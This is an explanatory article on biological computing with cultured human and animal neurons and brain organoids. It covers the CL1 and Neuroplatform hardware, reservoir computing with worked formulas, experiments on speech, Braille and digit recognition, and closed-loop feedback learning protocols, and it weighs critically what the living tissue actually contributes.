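# Computing with living neurons and brain tissue: how it works, its limits and what it would mean for AI

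## What is a computer made with living neurons?

A computer made with living neurons uses nerve cells, usually kept alive outside a body, to carry out one step of a calculation. The cells sit on a chip. Ordinary electronics send them electrical pulses that represent an input, such as a picture or the position of a ball in a video game, then record the cells' response and turn it into an answer or a movement. Researchers built the first such systems in the early 2000s. Two companies, Cortical Labs in Australia and FinalSpark in Switzerland, now let outsiders run experiments on their systems over the internet.

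Researchers have not agreed on a name for computing with living neurons. *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* (Agarwal, 2025) traces "organoid intelligence" to 2023, when Lena Smirnova of Johns Hopkins University and others proposed computing with brain organoids, which are small three-dimensional clumps of brain cells. Cortical Labs prefers "synthetic biological intelligence". *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey preprint from the Dresden University of Technology, uses that term only for closed-loop set-ups, in which the tissue's output changes what it is stimulated with next. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025), a review preprint with two Cortical Labs scientists among its authors, treats organoid intelligence as one branch of synthetic biological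 intelligence. Its definition therefore includes organoid experiments without feedback, which the Dresden definition excludes.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for electrical signalling. It holds a voltage across its outer membrane, and when it receives enough input in a short time, that voltage rises sharply and drops back within a few milliseconds, which is called a spike. Spikes are occasional, and between them the cell sends no signal. A spike travels down the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where the cell releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to spike. One pulse from outside can therefore set off spikes in thousands of cells, or in only a few before the activity dies out.

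Synapses change with use. If one cell regularly spikes a few milliseconds before another, the connection from the first to the second tends to strengthen, and if the order is reversed, it tends to weaken. Lasting change of this kind is called plasticity, and it is the main reason to hope that a dish of neurons could learn a task. It also makes a culture harder to work with, because the culture may have changed slightly by the day after an engineer calibrates it.

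The "neurons" in an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, have little in common with living neurons beyond the name. Each adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple function. Patel and colleagues cite modelling work in which it took a network with five to eight hidden layers to reproduce how a single human pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, turns inputs into outputs. Without the contribution of one type of receptor, a single layer was enough. This is good evidence that single neurons are complex, but much weaker evidence that a computer can use that complexity, since the machine reaches its neurons from outside, through a few dozen contacts. A programmer can also change any weight in an artificial network directly and see the effect at once. In *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing*,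 FinalSpark's own journal paper on its machine, Jordan, Kutter and colleagues (2024) concede that this is impossible with living tissue and that researchers still have to find other methods.

### From a skin cell to a chip

Neurons for these machines can come from animals, but both companies now use human neurons that are grown rather than taken from a brain. Technicians take skin or blood cells from an adult donor and reprogram them into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can become almost any cell type. They then use chemical signals to guide the stem cells to become neurons.

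*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Cortical Labs and Honda Research Institute Europe, describes the process in detail. The researchers blocked a series of signalling pathways to turn stem cells into neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and used a separate protocol for neurons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They froze the cortical cells on day 30 and the hippocampal cells on day 40. On the day of use, they thawed the cells, kept only batches with more than 90% alive, and placed them on chips with a coating that helps neurons stick. A week later, they added a drug for one day to stop any cells that were still dividing. They then replaced half the nutrient liquid three times a week, and first tested the cultures after 60 days on the chip. A culture therefore needs about three months of growth from the stem cell stage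 before it can be used for computing.

This method produces a flat culture, a thin layer of neurons that connect to one another on their own. Nearly every cell lies close to the chip, which makes stimulation and recording easy, but the connections follow no anatomical plan. To make a brain organoid, technicians let the same stem cells grow into a ball instead of a sheet. Organoids contain several cell types, including the support cells that surround neurons in a brain, and they reproduce some features of early brain development. But they stay immature. Agarwal describes the cells as fetal-like in structure and behaviour, and no two organoids behave alike.

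Other experiments use tissue that a real brain has already organised. A brain slice is a thin section cut from a brain and kept alive in a bath of fluid. Its circuits formed in an animal with senses and a body, so they have an architecture that no dish culture has. Researchers can also implant electrodes in the brain of a living animal, which supplies the blood flow, immune system and experience of the world that engineers otherwise have to replace or do without. Schottlender and colleagues put work on intact nervous systems in a separate category, brain–machine interfaces, because it usually aims to restore movement, sensation or thought to a patient. Slices and living animals are still useful comparisons for studying what neural tissue can compute, because they show what the same kind of cell does when development has arranged it properly.

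### How an electrode array records and stimulates

An electrode array, a flat chip dotted with small metal contacts, connects the tissue to the computer. Neuroscientists have recorded with such arrays since the 1970s. When a neuron near a contact spikes, the voltage there changes by some microvolts. Electronics sample this voltage many thousands of times a second, and software looks for the characteristic shape of a spike. For each spike, the software passes on only the electrode's number and the time.

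An electrode picks up whichever cells lie around it, so its number does not identify a particular neuron. Hogan, Doherty and colleagues (2026) note in *CL API*, a Cortical Labs preprint on the programming interface of the company's machine, that the signal also depends on the distance to the cells, their maturity and the density of the material between them. They therefore aimed for consistency rather than absolute accuracy, so that a given pulse is identical on every trial even if its strength is slightly off.

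The computer stimulates the tissue through the same contacts. A typical pulse in Hogan and colleagues' examples is a current of 2 microamperes for 200 microseconds, followed immediately by the same current in the opposite direction. The pulse starts roughly a tenth of a millisecond after a program requests it. To vary the electrical input, a program can change only the strength, length and frequency of the pulses, and how many electrodes deliver them at once.

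### One signal through a closed loop

Zhou and colleagues write the whole arrangement as three functions, one inside another:

output = decode(biology(encode(input)))

Encoding is the rule that turns task information into stimulation, and decoding is the rule that turns recorded spikes into an answer. The living tissue does the processing in between. In a simple example, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) rented a Cortical Labs machine in Melbourne and used it to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Their preprint, *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, comes from the same Dresden group as the survey.

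The input is a small grey image, 28 pixels by 28. Software averages it down to 4 by 4, giving one brightness value for each of sixteen electrodes. In the encoding that worked best, each value sets the rate of a short train of pulses, between about 8 and 50 a second. The pulses provoke spikes, which spread through the synapses. For a fixed time after the stimulation ends, the array records which electrodes pick up activity and when. A decoder, trained beforehand on the culture's responses to labelled digits, then labels the image "zero" or "one" according to where the earliest responses appear.

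The computer then checks whether the label is correct. If it is, the computer stimulates the culture at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. If not, it stimulates the culture at 5 pulses a second for four seconds. Then it sends the next image. A session of 1,000 images took about three hours.

The feedback leaves the encoder and the decoder exactly as they were. Its only possible target is the middle term, and Zhou and colleagues add a second equation for that:

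biology at the next step = g(feedback, biology now)

Here g stands for all the changes the cells make to themselves in response, from strengthening a synapse to growing a new one. Nobody can write g as a formula. The full version also lets the tissue change without feedback, because living networks drift spontaneously. Feedback may therefore alter the biology term, but each experiment has to show whether it does so in the direction the experimenter wants.

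In the digit experiment, the best configuration was 91.9% accurate before the culture received any feedback and 95.6% accurate with it. Most of the performance therefore came from a trained decoder reading a culture that had learned nothing about digits. The 3.7-point gain came from the best of 55 sessions with that type of encoding, all on a single culture, and the other types of encoding lost accuracy with feedback. The 95.6% is the accuracy of the whole system, so it would be misleading to say that the neurons themselves recognise digits that well.

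The neurons are the only living term in the formula. The encoder, the decoder, the image set or simulated world, the scoring and the rule for choosing feedback are all ordinary software. On Cortical Labs' machine, the experimenter writes them in Python, and a Linux driver and a reconfigurable chip handle the timing. Hogan and colleagues list what their interface guarantees to a programmer, such as the order of the pulses and an accurate record of when each one occurred. They also list what it does not guarantee, including "deterministic biological responses", so the same program can deliver the same pulses on two runs and get different responses.

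Some designs make the cells' contribution easier to isolate. When Zhou and colleagues had cultures steer a simulated agent towards food, they used a decoder that only counts spikes in three regions of the chip, and they kept the encoder and decoder fixed during each trial. If behaviour improves under those conditions, the improvement cannot come from the software learning. When a decoder keeps training while the tissue adapts, it is much harder to separate the contributions of the two.

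### Cortical Labs' CL1

The CL1 is a self-contained box that holds a flat culture of human neurons on an electrode array. Its maker, Cortical Labs, calls it the "world's first code deployable biological computer" in *Introducing the CL1*. According to Jacobs, in *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*, the array has 59 electrodes. The Dresden team counts 64, of which 60 are usable, and Zhou and colleagues describe their chips as having 60. These differences are too small to matter below.

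Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available* quotes Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, as saying that the life-support system around the culture filters out waste, controls the temperature, mixes the gases and circulates the nutrient liquid. The company says this keeps neurons alive for up to six months. Its own researchers did not always rely on the system. In Zhou and colleagues' study, only one of four experimental groups used the built-in pump to renew the liquid, and staff changed it by hand every day for the other three.

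A single CL1 unit costs about $35,000, and Jacobs gives $20,000 apiece for units in racks of thirty. The first 115 began shipping in 2025. Each unit draws about 23 watts, most of which cannot be going to the cells. Buyers need somebody who can look after the cells, but people can also use CL1 units remotely. Cortical Labs' *Cortical Cloud* page offers access from a web browser, and TechRadar's *You can now rent human brain cells on a silicon chip* puts the rent at $300 a week. Bloomberg Law's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) reported in March that Cortical Labs had unveiled what it calls a "biological data centre" in Melbourne and was building another in Singapore with DayOne, a data-centre operator. Both are small and hold CL1 units instead of servers. The same report put any challenge to mainstream chips "years or decades away".

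The CL1 is advertised as containing 800,000 neurons, a figure that TechRadar and the Dresden team both repeat. But in the company's own preprint of May 2026, Zhou and colleagues placed 100,000 cortical and 100,000 hippocampal neurons on a chip, a quarter of the advertised number but still more than 3,000 for every electrode. Some of their cultures left out the hippocampal cells, which would mean only about 100,000 neurons unless the team made up the difference. The 800,000 figure may come from the company's earlier Pong-playing system, for which Jacobs gives the same number. Any estimate of performance or energy per neuron depends on which figure is used, and the number plated is the better documented. Neither figure is a count of living neurons during an experiment, since cells die after plating.

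### FinalSpark's Neuroplatform

FinalSpark works with organoids. It sells no hardware, but customers can use its Neuroplatform in Switzerland over the internet. Each organoid is about half a millimetre across and contains about 10,000 neurons, according to Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons*. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, a paper by outside users, describes the rest of the apparatus. Every organoid sits on eight electrodes, spaced a fifth of a millimetre apart. Four organoids share an array, and the platform has four arrays, for a total of sixteen organoids and 128 electrodes. A pump continuously supplies fresh nutrient liquid. There are a little over a thousand neurons per electrode, somewhat fewer than on the CL1, but the electrodes touch only the surface of the organoid and are poorly placed to record from its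 middle.

The organoids last about 100 days. Scientific American gives this as an average, while the Braille paper gives it as the lifespan possible under favourable conditions. Jordan and colleagues say that some live longer. The company has to keep making replacements, and it had between 2,000 and 3,000 organoids in house when Scientific American reported on it. The platform can deliver feedback through dopamine, a chemical that brains use in signalling reward, as well as through electrical pulses.

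Scientific American reported a rent of $500 a month soon after the launch in 2024. FinalSpark's *INSTANT ACCESS TO HUMAN NEURONS* page has since listed university access from $1,000 a month plus a $1,000 set-up fee, with free use for selected projects and individual quotes for industry. The basic plan gives one user access to four organoids shared with other customers, while a dedicated plan reserves four for a single client. Customers on both plans work through a Python interface without handling the cells, and they also get data storage and technical support.

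### Machines that only resemble this one

Two other technologies often appear in the same articles but contain no living cells. A neuromorphic chip, such as Intel's Loihi or IBM's TrueNorth, is a silicon chip whose circuits imitate some property of neurons, usually that they stay idle until a spike arrives. *Computing inspired by the brain*, a journal review by Brown and Varghese (2026), presents organoid intelligence as a frontier that builds on neuromorphic computing. That is a fair account of the history, but neuromorphic chips are well ahead as engineering. Patel and colleagues, who have every reason to favour living tissue, acknowledge that such hardware is currently more scalable and robust.

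Brain emulation is a software project. Its aim is to map the neurons and connections of a particular brain and simulate them on conventional computers. An emulation, if anyone achieved one for a human brain, would be a program that its owner could stop, store and duplicate. A culture on a CL1 is a perishable object. Results from one of these fields therefore transfer poorly to the others, and a success with a neuromorphic chip is no evidence that neurons in a dish can do the same. (There are also computers made from bacteria, fungi and DNA. Some of those are alive, but none has neurons.)

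### Who pays, and what for

Funding comes from several sources, and the known sums are modest. FinalSpark's founders first financed it with the proceeds of an earlier start-up. Cortical Labs sells machines and machine time; if all of the first 115 units sold at list price, they brought in between $2.3 million and $4 million. At least two large companies have some connection with the work: researchers from Honda's research institute co-authored the May 2026 preprint, and the Dresden group is part of a university chair named after Deutsche Telekom. Most of the other customers are university researchers. At the time of Scientific American's report, teams at 34 universities had asked to use the Neuroplatform and nine institutions had received access.

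The marketing is largely about computing. Cortical Labs says on its home page that its neural systems "require minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks", but experiments so far have not shown this for any task most people would call complex. Its product page is more practical and is aimed at medical and research laboratories that want to study disease or test compounds on human neurons without using animals. Most current use of such tissue is biomedical. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, a review of organoid methods, classifies links between organoids and computers as "exploratory" systems.

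The renters are a more mixed group. The users FinalSpark quotes include roboticists at the University of Bristol, several people working on training algorithms, and Kyle Wedgwood of the University of Exeter, who uses the platform to study how memory might be restored after diseases such as Alzheimer's. Smirnova, who helped launch organoid intelligence as a programme, told Agarwal that for the foreseeable future her team will keep using organoids to understand and treat neurological conditions.

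## How can living tissue compute without being trained?

In the Dresden digit experiment, the system labelled 91.9% of images correctly before the culture had received any feedback. It used reservoir computing. Engineers feed inputs into a complicated dynamic system, called the "reservoir", without adjusting anything inside it, and train only the decoder that reads its response. This suits living neurons because no programmer can set a synapse to a chosen value. *Computing with Living Neurons* (Kim, Dou and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Illinois, gives this as a reason for using the method.

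The idea began as a theory of how brains might process signals. According to *Minimal approach to neuro-inspired information processing*, Buonomano and Merzenich proposed leaving a random network untrained and putting a simple classifier on its output, and Maass and coworkers proposed something similar in 2002. The method also works without neurons. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), a survey of computing with unusual materials, lists a bucket of water and soft robot bodies among the reservoirs that researchers have demonstrated. A neuron culture is therefore notable as a reservoir only if it does something that a bucket of water, or the classifier without a reservoir, would not.

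### From pulses to an answer

After the encoder sends its pulses into the culture, the electrode array counts the spikes at each electrode during a short window. N electrodes give a list of N numbers, written x(t), which describes the state of the culture at time t. N was 8 for a single organoid on FinalSpark's platform, 128 in Illinois and 4,096 in an Italian experiment described below. Researchers call a long list like this "high-dimensional".

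The decoder multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results:

y = Wx

W is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. To find W, the experimenter presents a set of training inputs whose correct answers are known. The responses become the columns of a matrix X and the correct answers the columns of a matrix Y. A common way to choose W is ridge regression, which minimises

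‖Y − WX‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error on the training examples. The second is a penalty on large weights, and the experimenter picks the number λ to set how much it counts. The best W has an exact formula, in which I is the identity matrix and ᵀ swaps rows and columns:

W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

A laptop can calculate this in one step, without the many rounds of adjustment that an artificial neural network needs. The penalty matters most when there are more electrodes than training examples. With 4,096 weights per answer and a few hundred examples, countless choices of W fit the training data perfectly, and most of them also fit the noise. Kim and colleagues used a ridge classifier, while other groups use logistic regression or a single-layer perceptron. The three methods measure error differently, but all draw straight boundaries.

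### Two classes that no line can separate

A straight boundary is a serious limitation that the reservoir is meant to overcome. For example, two electrodes, a and b, might each deliver a pulse (1) or not (0). To compute the function XOR, the system should answer 1 if exactly one electrode is active and 0 otherwise.

| a | b | correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
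| 1 | 1 | 0 |

No weighted sum of a and b can do this, even with a constant added. The outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) always add up to the same total as the outputs for (0,1) and (1,0). But the first two outputs would both have to be below the decision threshold and the other two above it, which would make the first total smaller.

Now suppose that the pulses go into a culture, and that one neuron there spikes only when both pulses arrive together. Its response is the product ab. The decoder now reads three numbers, a, b and ab, and a weighted sum is enough:

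y = a + b − 2ab

This gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required. The ridge formula finds these weights when λ is zero. With λ = 0.1, they shrink to 0.78, 0.78 and −1.42, and the outputs become 0, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.14, still on the correct sides of one half.

Nobody had to design the neuron that responds to both pulses. Neurons have thresholds, so some in a large random network are likely to respond roughly this way, and the fitting procedure gives them suitable weights. But most of the network's responses may be irrelevant to the task, and Fischer and colleagues point out that a reservoir may have to be substantially larger than a fully trained network to reach the same accuracy.

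### Fading memory

Speech and other signals unfold over time, so a decoder that reads only the present moment needs a reservoir that retains some trace of the past. That trace also has to disappear, and *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* defines fading memory as the property that an input's influence on the system's state fades with time.

The simplest example is a single unit that keeps half of its previous value at every step and adds the new input:

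x(t) = 0.5x(t − 1) + u(t)

A pulse followed by a pause leaves the unit at 0.5, while a pause followed by a pulse leaves it at 1, so one reading at the end can tell the two sequences apart. Ten steps after a pulse, less than a thousandth of it remains, so old inputs no longer interfere with new ones. If the trace never faded, the same word would produce a different response each time, depending on everything the system had received before it.

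An input leaves only a short trace in living tissue. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, a study from Bristol, found that an organoid's activity usually returned to its earlier level within 60 milliseconds after a single pulse, and within about 100 milliseconds after a longer train of pulses. Living tissue also fits the theory poorly, because the theory assumes that the reservoir itself stays the same. *Reservoir computing in simulated neuronal cultures* (2026) notes that biological neurons are noisy, that they are active without any input, and that their connections keep changing.

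### Speech, and the control it needs

A reservoir can only rearrange the information it receives about the input into a form that a simple decoder can use. The accuracy of the whole system is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison. Two useful controls are fitting the same decoder directly to the input and replacing the tissue with a simulated random network of similar size. Researchers often run a weaker test in which they shuffle the recorded spikes among the electrodes, and accuracy falls to chance. This confirms that the decoder relied on a real pattern in the response, but a bundle of wires running from input to output would also pass the test.

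The best-known living reservoir is Brainoware, which Cai and colleagues published in 2023. They placed brain organoids on a high-density electrode array and used them to recognise spoken Japanese vowels and predict a chaotic series of numbers. Features of the speech determined which electrodes were active and how strongly. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*, a review, reports an accuracy of 78.0% (± 5.2 points) for speech with a logistic-regression decoder, and a regression score of 0.8233 for the chaotic series, where 1 would be perfect.

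*Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, another review, reports that speech accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% after training. Some of that gain might come from learning inside the tissue, which is separate from reservoir computing. Neither figure measures how well the same logistic regression would do on the sound features alone. That comparison matters especially for speech, because software has usually transformed the sound a good deal before it reaches any reservoir. If this preprocessing is non-linear, it can do part of the work credited to the reservoir. *Role of non-linear data processing on speech recognition task* (Abreu Araujo, Riou and colleagues, 2020) examined this issue for reservoirs made of magnetic devices.

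Sumi and colleagues, also in 2023, did run the control. They grew rat cortical neurons on a surface patterned to divide the culture into modules, and used the culture to classify speech. According to Asia Research News' *Artificially Cultured Brains Improve Processing of Time Series Data*, when they switched to a different speaker without retraining the decoder, accuracy dropped but stayed above chance, whereas a linear classifier applied directly to the input signal could not do the task. More modular cultures did better.

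This is the best evidence in this section that tissue contributed something to a classification. The culture evidently turned different speakers' versions of a word into responses similar enough for the decoder to treat alike. But beating chance is a weak test, and a simulated network with loops and thresholds might do the same, so the result does not establish that the transformation had to be biological.

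### Braille with three organoids

The Bristol Braille study first appeared as a preprint in 2025. Its researchers mounted a touch sensor on a robot arm and slid it across the 26 Braille letters at five depths, ten times each, making 1,300 recordings. They divided the sensor's surface into eight regions, one for each electrode under an organoid. Four features of the touch in each region set the number, length, strength and starting time of that electrode's pulses. The array counted spikes at each electrode for half a second, and a support vector machine, a standard classifier, predicted the letter from those counts.

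With one organoid, accuracy was between 57% and 67%, compared with a chance level of just under 4%. The researchers then sent the same pattern to three organoids and gave the classifier all 24 spike counts, which raised accuracy to 83%.

They also trained the same kind of classifier on the stimulation pattern itself, which consists of 32 numbers, and it scored 82%. Each organoid on its own therefore lost a good deal of the information in the pattern. The researchers present this as evidence that the organoids preserve the structure of the input, which is reasonable, but using three organoids together raised the score for identifying Braille letters by only one percentage point over using none.

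The researchers base their case for the organoids on tests with noise. When they corrupted half of the channels in four ways, the three-organoid system kept accuracies of 83%, 82%, 72% and 68%, while the classifier given the stimulation pattern fell to 55%, 67%, 59% and 65%. The differences are large in three of the four cases. However, the researchers added the noise to the spike counts after recording them, so the noise never affected the organoids themselves. The classifier had three organoids' responses to the same letter, so when some counts were wrong, others could make up for them. A fair comparison would use three slightly different software copies of the stimulation pattern, which might offer similar protection.

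### Digits

In *Neuro-Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing*, a 2026 preprint from Pisa, Ciampi, Iannello and colleagues used neurons grown from mouse embryonic stem cells on an array of 4,096 electrodes. They presented each shape by stimulating electrodes arranged in that shape. They ignored the responses from the area around those electrodes, so the decoder had to rely on activity that had spread through the network. They recorded nine sessions for each set of digits, from three replicates of one culture on three days.

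The culture did well on easy shapes, with 98% accuracy on four single points and 92% on bars at four angles. It averaged about 71% on ten digits drawn like those on an electronic clock. For handwritten digits, Ciampi and colleagues used 200 images from MNIST, a standard collection. Accuracy was 37% on the first day, 34% on the second and 33% on the third, compared with around 10% by chance.

The 71% accuracy on clock digits means little by itself. Every "3" was the same pattern of electrodes, so a decoder that read the stimulation pattern directly would never make a mistake. The 71% measures how much of that perfectly clear signal could still be read after it passed through the culture. MNIST is a fairer test because the images vary. A linear classifier trained on the raw pixels of all 60,000 training images classifies about 90% of digits correctly. The culture had far fewer examples and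 coarser images, so the gap is not entirely due to the culture itself.

Ciampi and colleagues ran the other control, a simulated reservoir of 4,096 units with added noise modelled on the culture's spontaneous activity. The simulation did worse than the culture on single points (82%), better on bars (98%) and about equally well on the clock digits. They attribute its poor result on single points to the way they injected the noise, and regard the simulation in general as an approximate upper bound on the culture's performance.

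The timing results fit the theory less well. Accuracy on the clock digits was highest when the decoder used only the first 5 milliseconds of the response, about long enough for a signal to cross one synapse, and it fell as the window grew longer. The later activity, when signals circulate through the network's loops, should make a culture a powerful reservoir, but including it made the answers worse. Recognizing a still image does not require memory, so this may not hold for speech, but it suggests that the culture was acting more like a noisy relay than a rich dynamic system.

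A culture's structure may help it compute. Cortical Labs' poster abstract *Biological Reservoir Computing Using Modular Human iPSC-Derived Neuronal Networks* reports up to 88% accuracy on MNIST with human neurons on the company's CL1, though the median culture did considerably worse. The best cultures mixed cortical and hippocampal neurons in small connected compartments, and they clearly outperformed ordinary flat cultures and organoids. Control data with matching firing rates stayed at chance, which rules out the decoder using only the overall amount of activity. But the abstract doesn't report how the same decoder performs directly on the encoded images, so the neurons' own contribution is unknown.

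*Comparative Analysis of Artificial, Spiking, and Biological Neural Networks for Reservoir Computing* (Monma, 2026), another poster abstract, compares living and simulated reservoirs directly. Monma and colleagues at Tohoku University projected digits from two classes onto rat cortical neurons that they had made sensitive to light. The living cultures were at least as accurate as simulated networks of the same size. The researchers suggest that the branching shape of real neurons enriches the response. If the result holds up, it is evidence that, neuron for neuron, living cells do more than the simplified units in a simulation. But comparing networks of equal size favors the culture, because a simulated network is easy to enlarge.

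Monma and colleagues trained their decoder with FORCE learning, which keeps correcting the weights while the system runs instead of calculating them once. Other researchers used the same procedure to make rat cultures produce signals rather than labels. That study appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *Living Brain Cells Enable Machine Learning Computations*, and Neuroscience News compares the signals to those involved in controlling movement. Simulated networks could already produce such signals with FORCE learning, so the advance was getting living networks to do the same.

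### Drift and "knowledge transplant"

When Ciampi and colleagues trained a decoder on the first day and did not retrain it, its accuracy on the clock digits was 46% on the second day and 37% on the third. When they retrained it each day, its accuracy stayed near 70%. The culture's activity still differed from digit to digit, but the pattern for each digit had changed.

Kim and colleagues studied this problem on a much larger scale, with more than 500 cultures of mouse motor neurons. They made the cells sensitive to blue light, delivered inputs as flashes of it, and recorded the responses electrically. Each of the ten input patterns was a different number of flashes, from one to ten, within 0.9 seconds. The decoder had to identify the pattern from the firing rates at 128 electrodes after the flashes had ended. The researchers trained it for an hour on 3,600 examples, then tested it for twelve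 hours without changing it.

In one study, a culture's spontaneous activity predicted its usefulness. The best type, which made up 44% of the cultures, produced bursts about once a second against a background of single spikes. It reached about 80% accuracy, and the top few per cent of all cultures came close to 95%. Cultures without coordinated activity did poorly. After one or two hours, accuracy declined in every type.

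The task is a good test of fading memory, because the decoder had to infer the number of flashes from activity that remained afterwards. But it cannot show that a culture is a useful classifier, because any program given the flashes as input would only have to count them.

To slow the decline, the researchers added a faint light that rose and fell once a second, at a tenth of the intensity of the inputs. This technique, which they call chaos control, kept the cultures' bursts in step with the flashes. Accuracy stayed above 60% for up to about six hours, roughly 3.5 times as long as before. Beyond that, the cultures gradually stopped responding to rapid flashes, and the researchers offer no remedy.

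They then reused a trained decoder on a new culture. Suppose an "expert" culture has a fully trained decoder and a "student" culture of the same type has none. The researchers give the student a small number of inputs and look for a geometric transformation, T, that maps its responses onto the expert's. They then run the transformation backwards to convert the expert's weights into weights for the student:

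W_student = T⁻¹W_expert

Within about ten minutes, decoders that started this way were more accurate than decoders trained from scratch ever became, and after an hour they were about 20% ahead. This is a practical gain for tissue that lasts only weeks. The name "knowledge transplant" is misleading, because W is a table of numbers in a conventional computer, and the procedure neither copies anything from the expert's cells nor changes the student's. The method worked because the researchers first chose cultures with similar activity, and they tried it only on the two best types.

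### Logic gates made of neurons

Engineers can also avoid training by building the computation into the shape of the network. *Neural Circuits on a Chip* describes an early example by Feinerman and colleagues. They grew two groups of neurons connected only by a thin bridge of the cells' fibres. The bridge held few fibres, so it acted as a threshold that only the largest bursts of activity could cross. They built an AND gate from two of these devices in parallel, in which a burst stands for 1 and the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1.

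In *Engineered biological neuronal networks as basic logic operators*, a 2025 journal paper from ETH Zurich, Küchler, Vulić and colleagues guided neurons through tiny silicone channels to make circuits with two inputs and one output. The circuits could perform OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and NAND, which gives 1 unless both inputs are 1. NAND matters because engineers can, in principle, build any digital circuit from enough copies of it.

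That would require the output of one living gate to drive the next reliably, which is much harder than running a single gate. Unlike XOR, OR and NAND each need only one threshold on a weighted sum, so a linear decoder connected straight to the two inputs would compute either without error. The experiment is therefore best understood as a test of how precisely researchers can wire neurons together.

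## Can neurons in a dish learn from feedback?

In reservoir computing, researchers train the decoder and leave the tissue alone, whereas in a learning experiment they keep the encoder and decoder fixed and use feedback to change the neurons until the system performs better. *Neurally Controlled Computer-simulated Animals* (DeMarse, Wagenaar and colleagues, 2000), a conference abstract on the first culture to steer a simulated animal, gives the usual definition of learning as a change in behaviour that results from experience. This definition is so broad that it includes a culture that responds more weakly after an hour of stimulation. To show that feedback taught the culture something, researchers have to show that its behaviour moved towards the goal, and that it did so because the feedback depended on performance.

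It is not obvious why neurons in a dish would learn from feedback. When an animal finds food, its brain releases dopamine, which helps determine which recently used synapses grow stronger. In UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task*, Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis, says that lab-grown cortical tissue has no dopamine, no sensory experience, no body to keep alive and no goals. When a culture plays a computer game, the score exists only in the computer. The neurons receive electrical pulses, and nothing about a pulse marks it as a reward or a punishment. Anyone who claims that feedback taught a culture to play better therefore has to explain how pulses could change its synapses in ways that improve play.

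### How feedback could work without a reward

One proposal, which Shahaf and Marom introduced in 2001, is to stimulate the culture until it produces the desired response and then stop. Repeated pulses keep changing the network, so stopping them as soon as the response appears leaves the network roughly in the state that produced it.

Ordinary plasticity could give this process a direction, because the change in a connection depends on the order in which the two cells spike. Suppose the pulses make neuron A spike, and neuron B then spikes and produces the desired response. This order strengthens the connection from A to B. If the pulses continued, A would soon spike again, sometimes just after B, which would weaken the connection and undo part of the change. But if B's spike switches the pulses off, A's later spikes don't occur. The connection keeps most of its added strength, so B responds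 more readily next time. Theorists call this "learning by stimulation avoidance". Neither cell has any information about the goal, which is specified only by the rule for switching off the pulses.

The second proposal comes from the free-energy principle, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It starts from a measure of how unexpected an input o is:

surprise = −ln p(o)

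Here p(o) is the probability of the input according to the system's internal model of the world. An input with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69, while one with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of 4.6. A brain usually cannot calculate this directly, so the theory uses a quantity called free energy:

F = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)]

Here, s stands for the hidden causes of the input, and q(s) is the system's current guess about them. The KL term measures how far that guess is from the best possible one, and it is never negative. Free energy is therefore never lower than surprise, so reducing free energy lowers the upper limit on surprise. The system can do this by improving its guess or by acting to make its inputs more predictable.

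This suggests a way to train a culture. After a success, the computer delivers the same orderly pulses every time, and after a failure it delivers pulses at random times and places. No model can predict random pulses, so the culture can reduce surprise only by failing less often. The theory makes the large assumption that living networks tend to settle into activity that makes their input predictable, though it doesn't require them to enjoy order. Testing this assumption directly would require identifying p and q in a dish of neurons, which is much harder than measuring a score.

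In the third method, an algorithm searches for effective training pulses by trying different ones and repeating those that were followed by better performance. This requires only that the tissue is plastic and that different pulses change it in different ways. Chao, Bakkum and Potter (2008), in *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, explain that a search is needed because a culture wires itself unpredictably, so nobody can know beforehand what a given pulse pattern will do to it. They cite earlier work in which strong stimulation at one site strengthened some of a culture's responses and weakened others, depending on which electrode evoked them.

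### The first closed loops

Shahaf and Marom stimulated cultured rat cortical neurons at one site, at most about once a second, and monitored another electrode that rarely detected a spike at the required delay after a pulse. When it began to detect such spikes after at least two pulses in ten, they stopped, let the culture rest and started again. Over repeated rounds, the cultures reached this target sooner. They did not show the same improvement when stimulation ended regardless of the response.

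*The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks* (Le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten, 2010) tested the protocol again because the original experiments "appeared difficult to repeat". It failed in some of their experiments, but on average the trained response improved significantly. Connections in the network also changed much more than they did over a similar period of random stimulation or none. This is decent evidence that stop-on-success training affects a culture. But the target was a single response at a single electrode, and Chao and colleagues describe it as learning in one direction only, because the method could increase a response but could not teach a culture when to reduce it.

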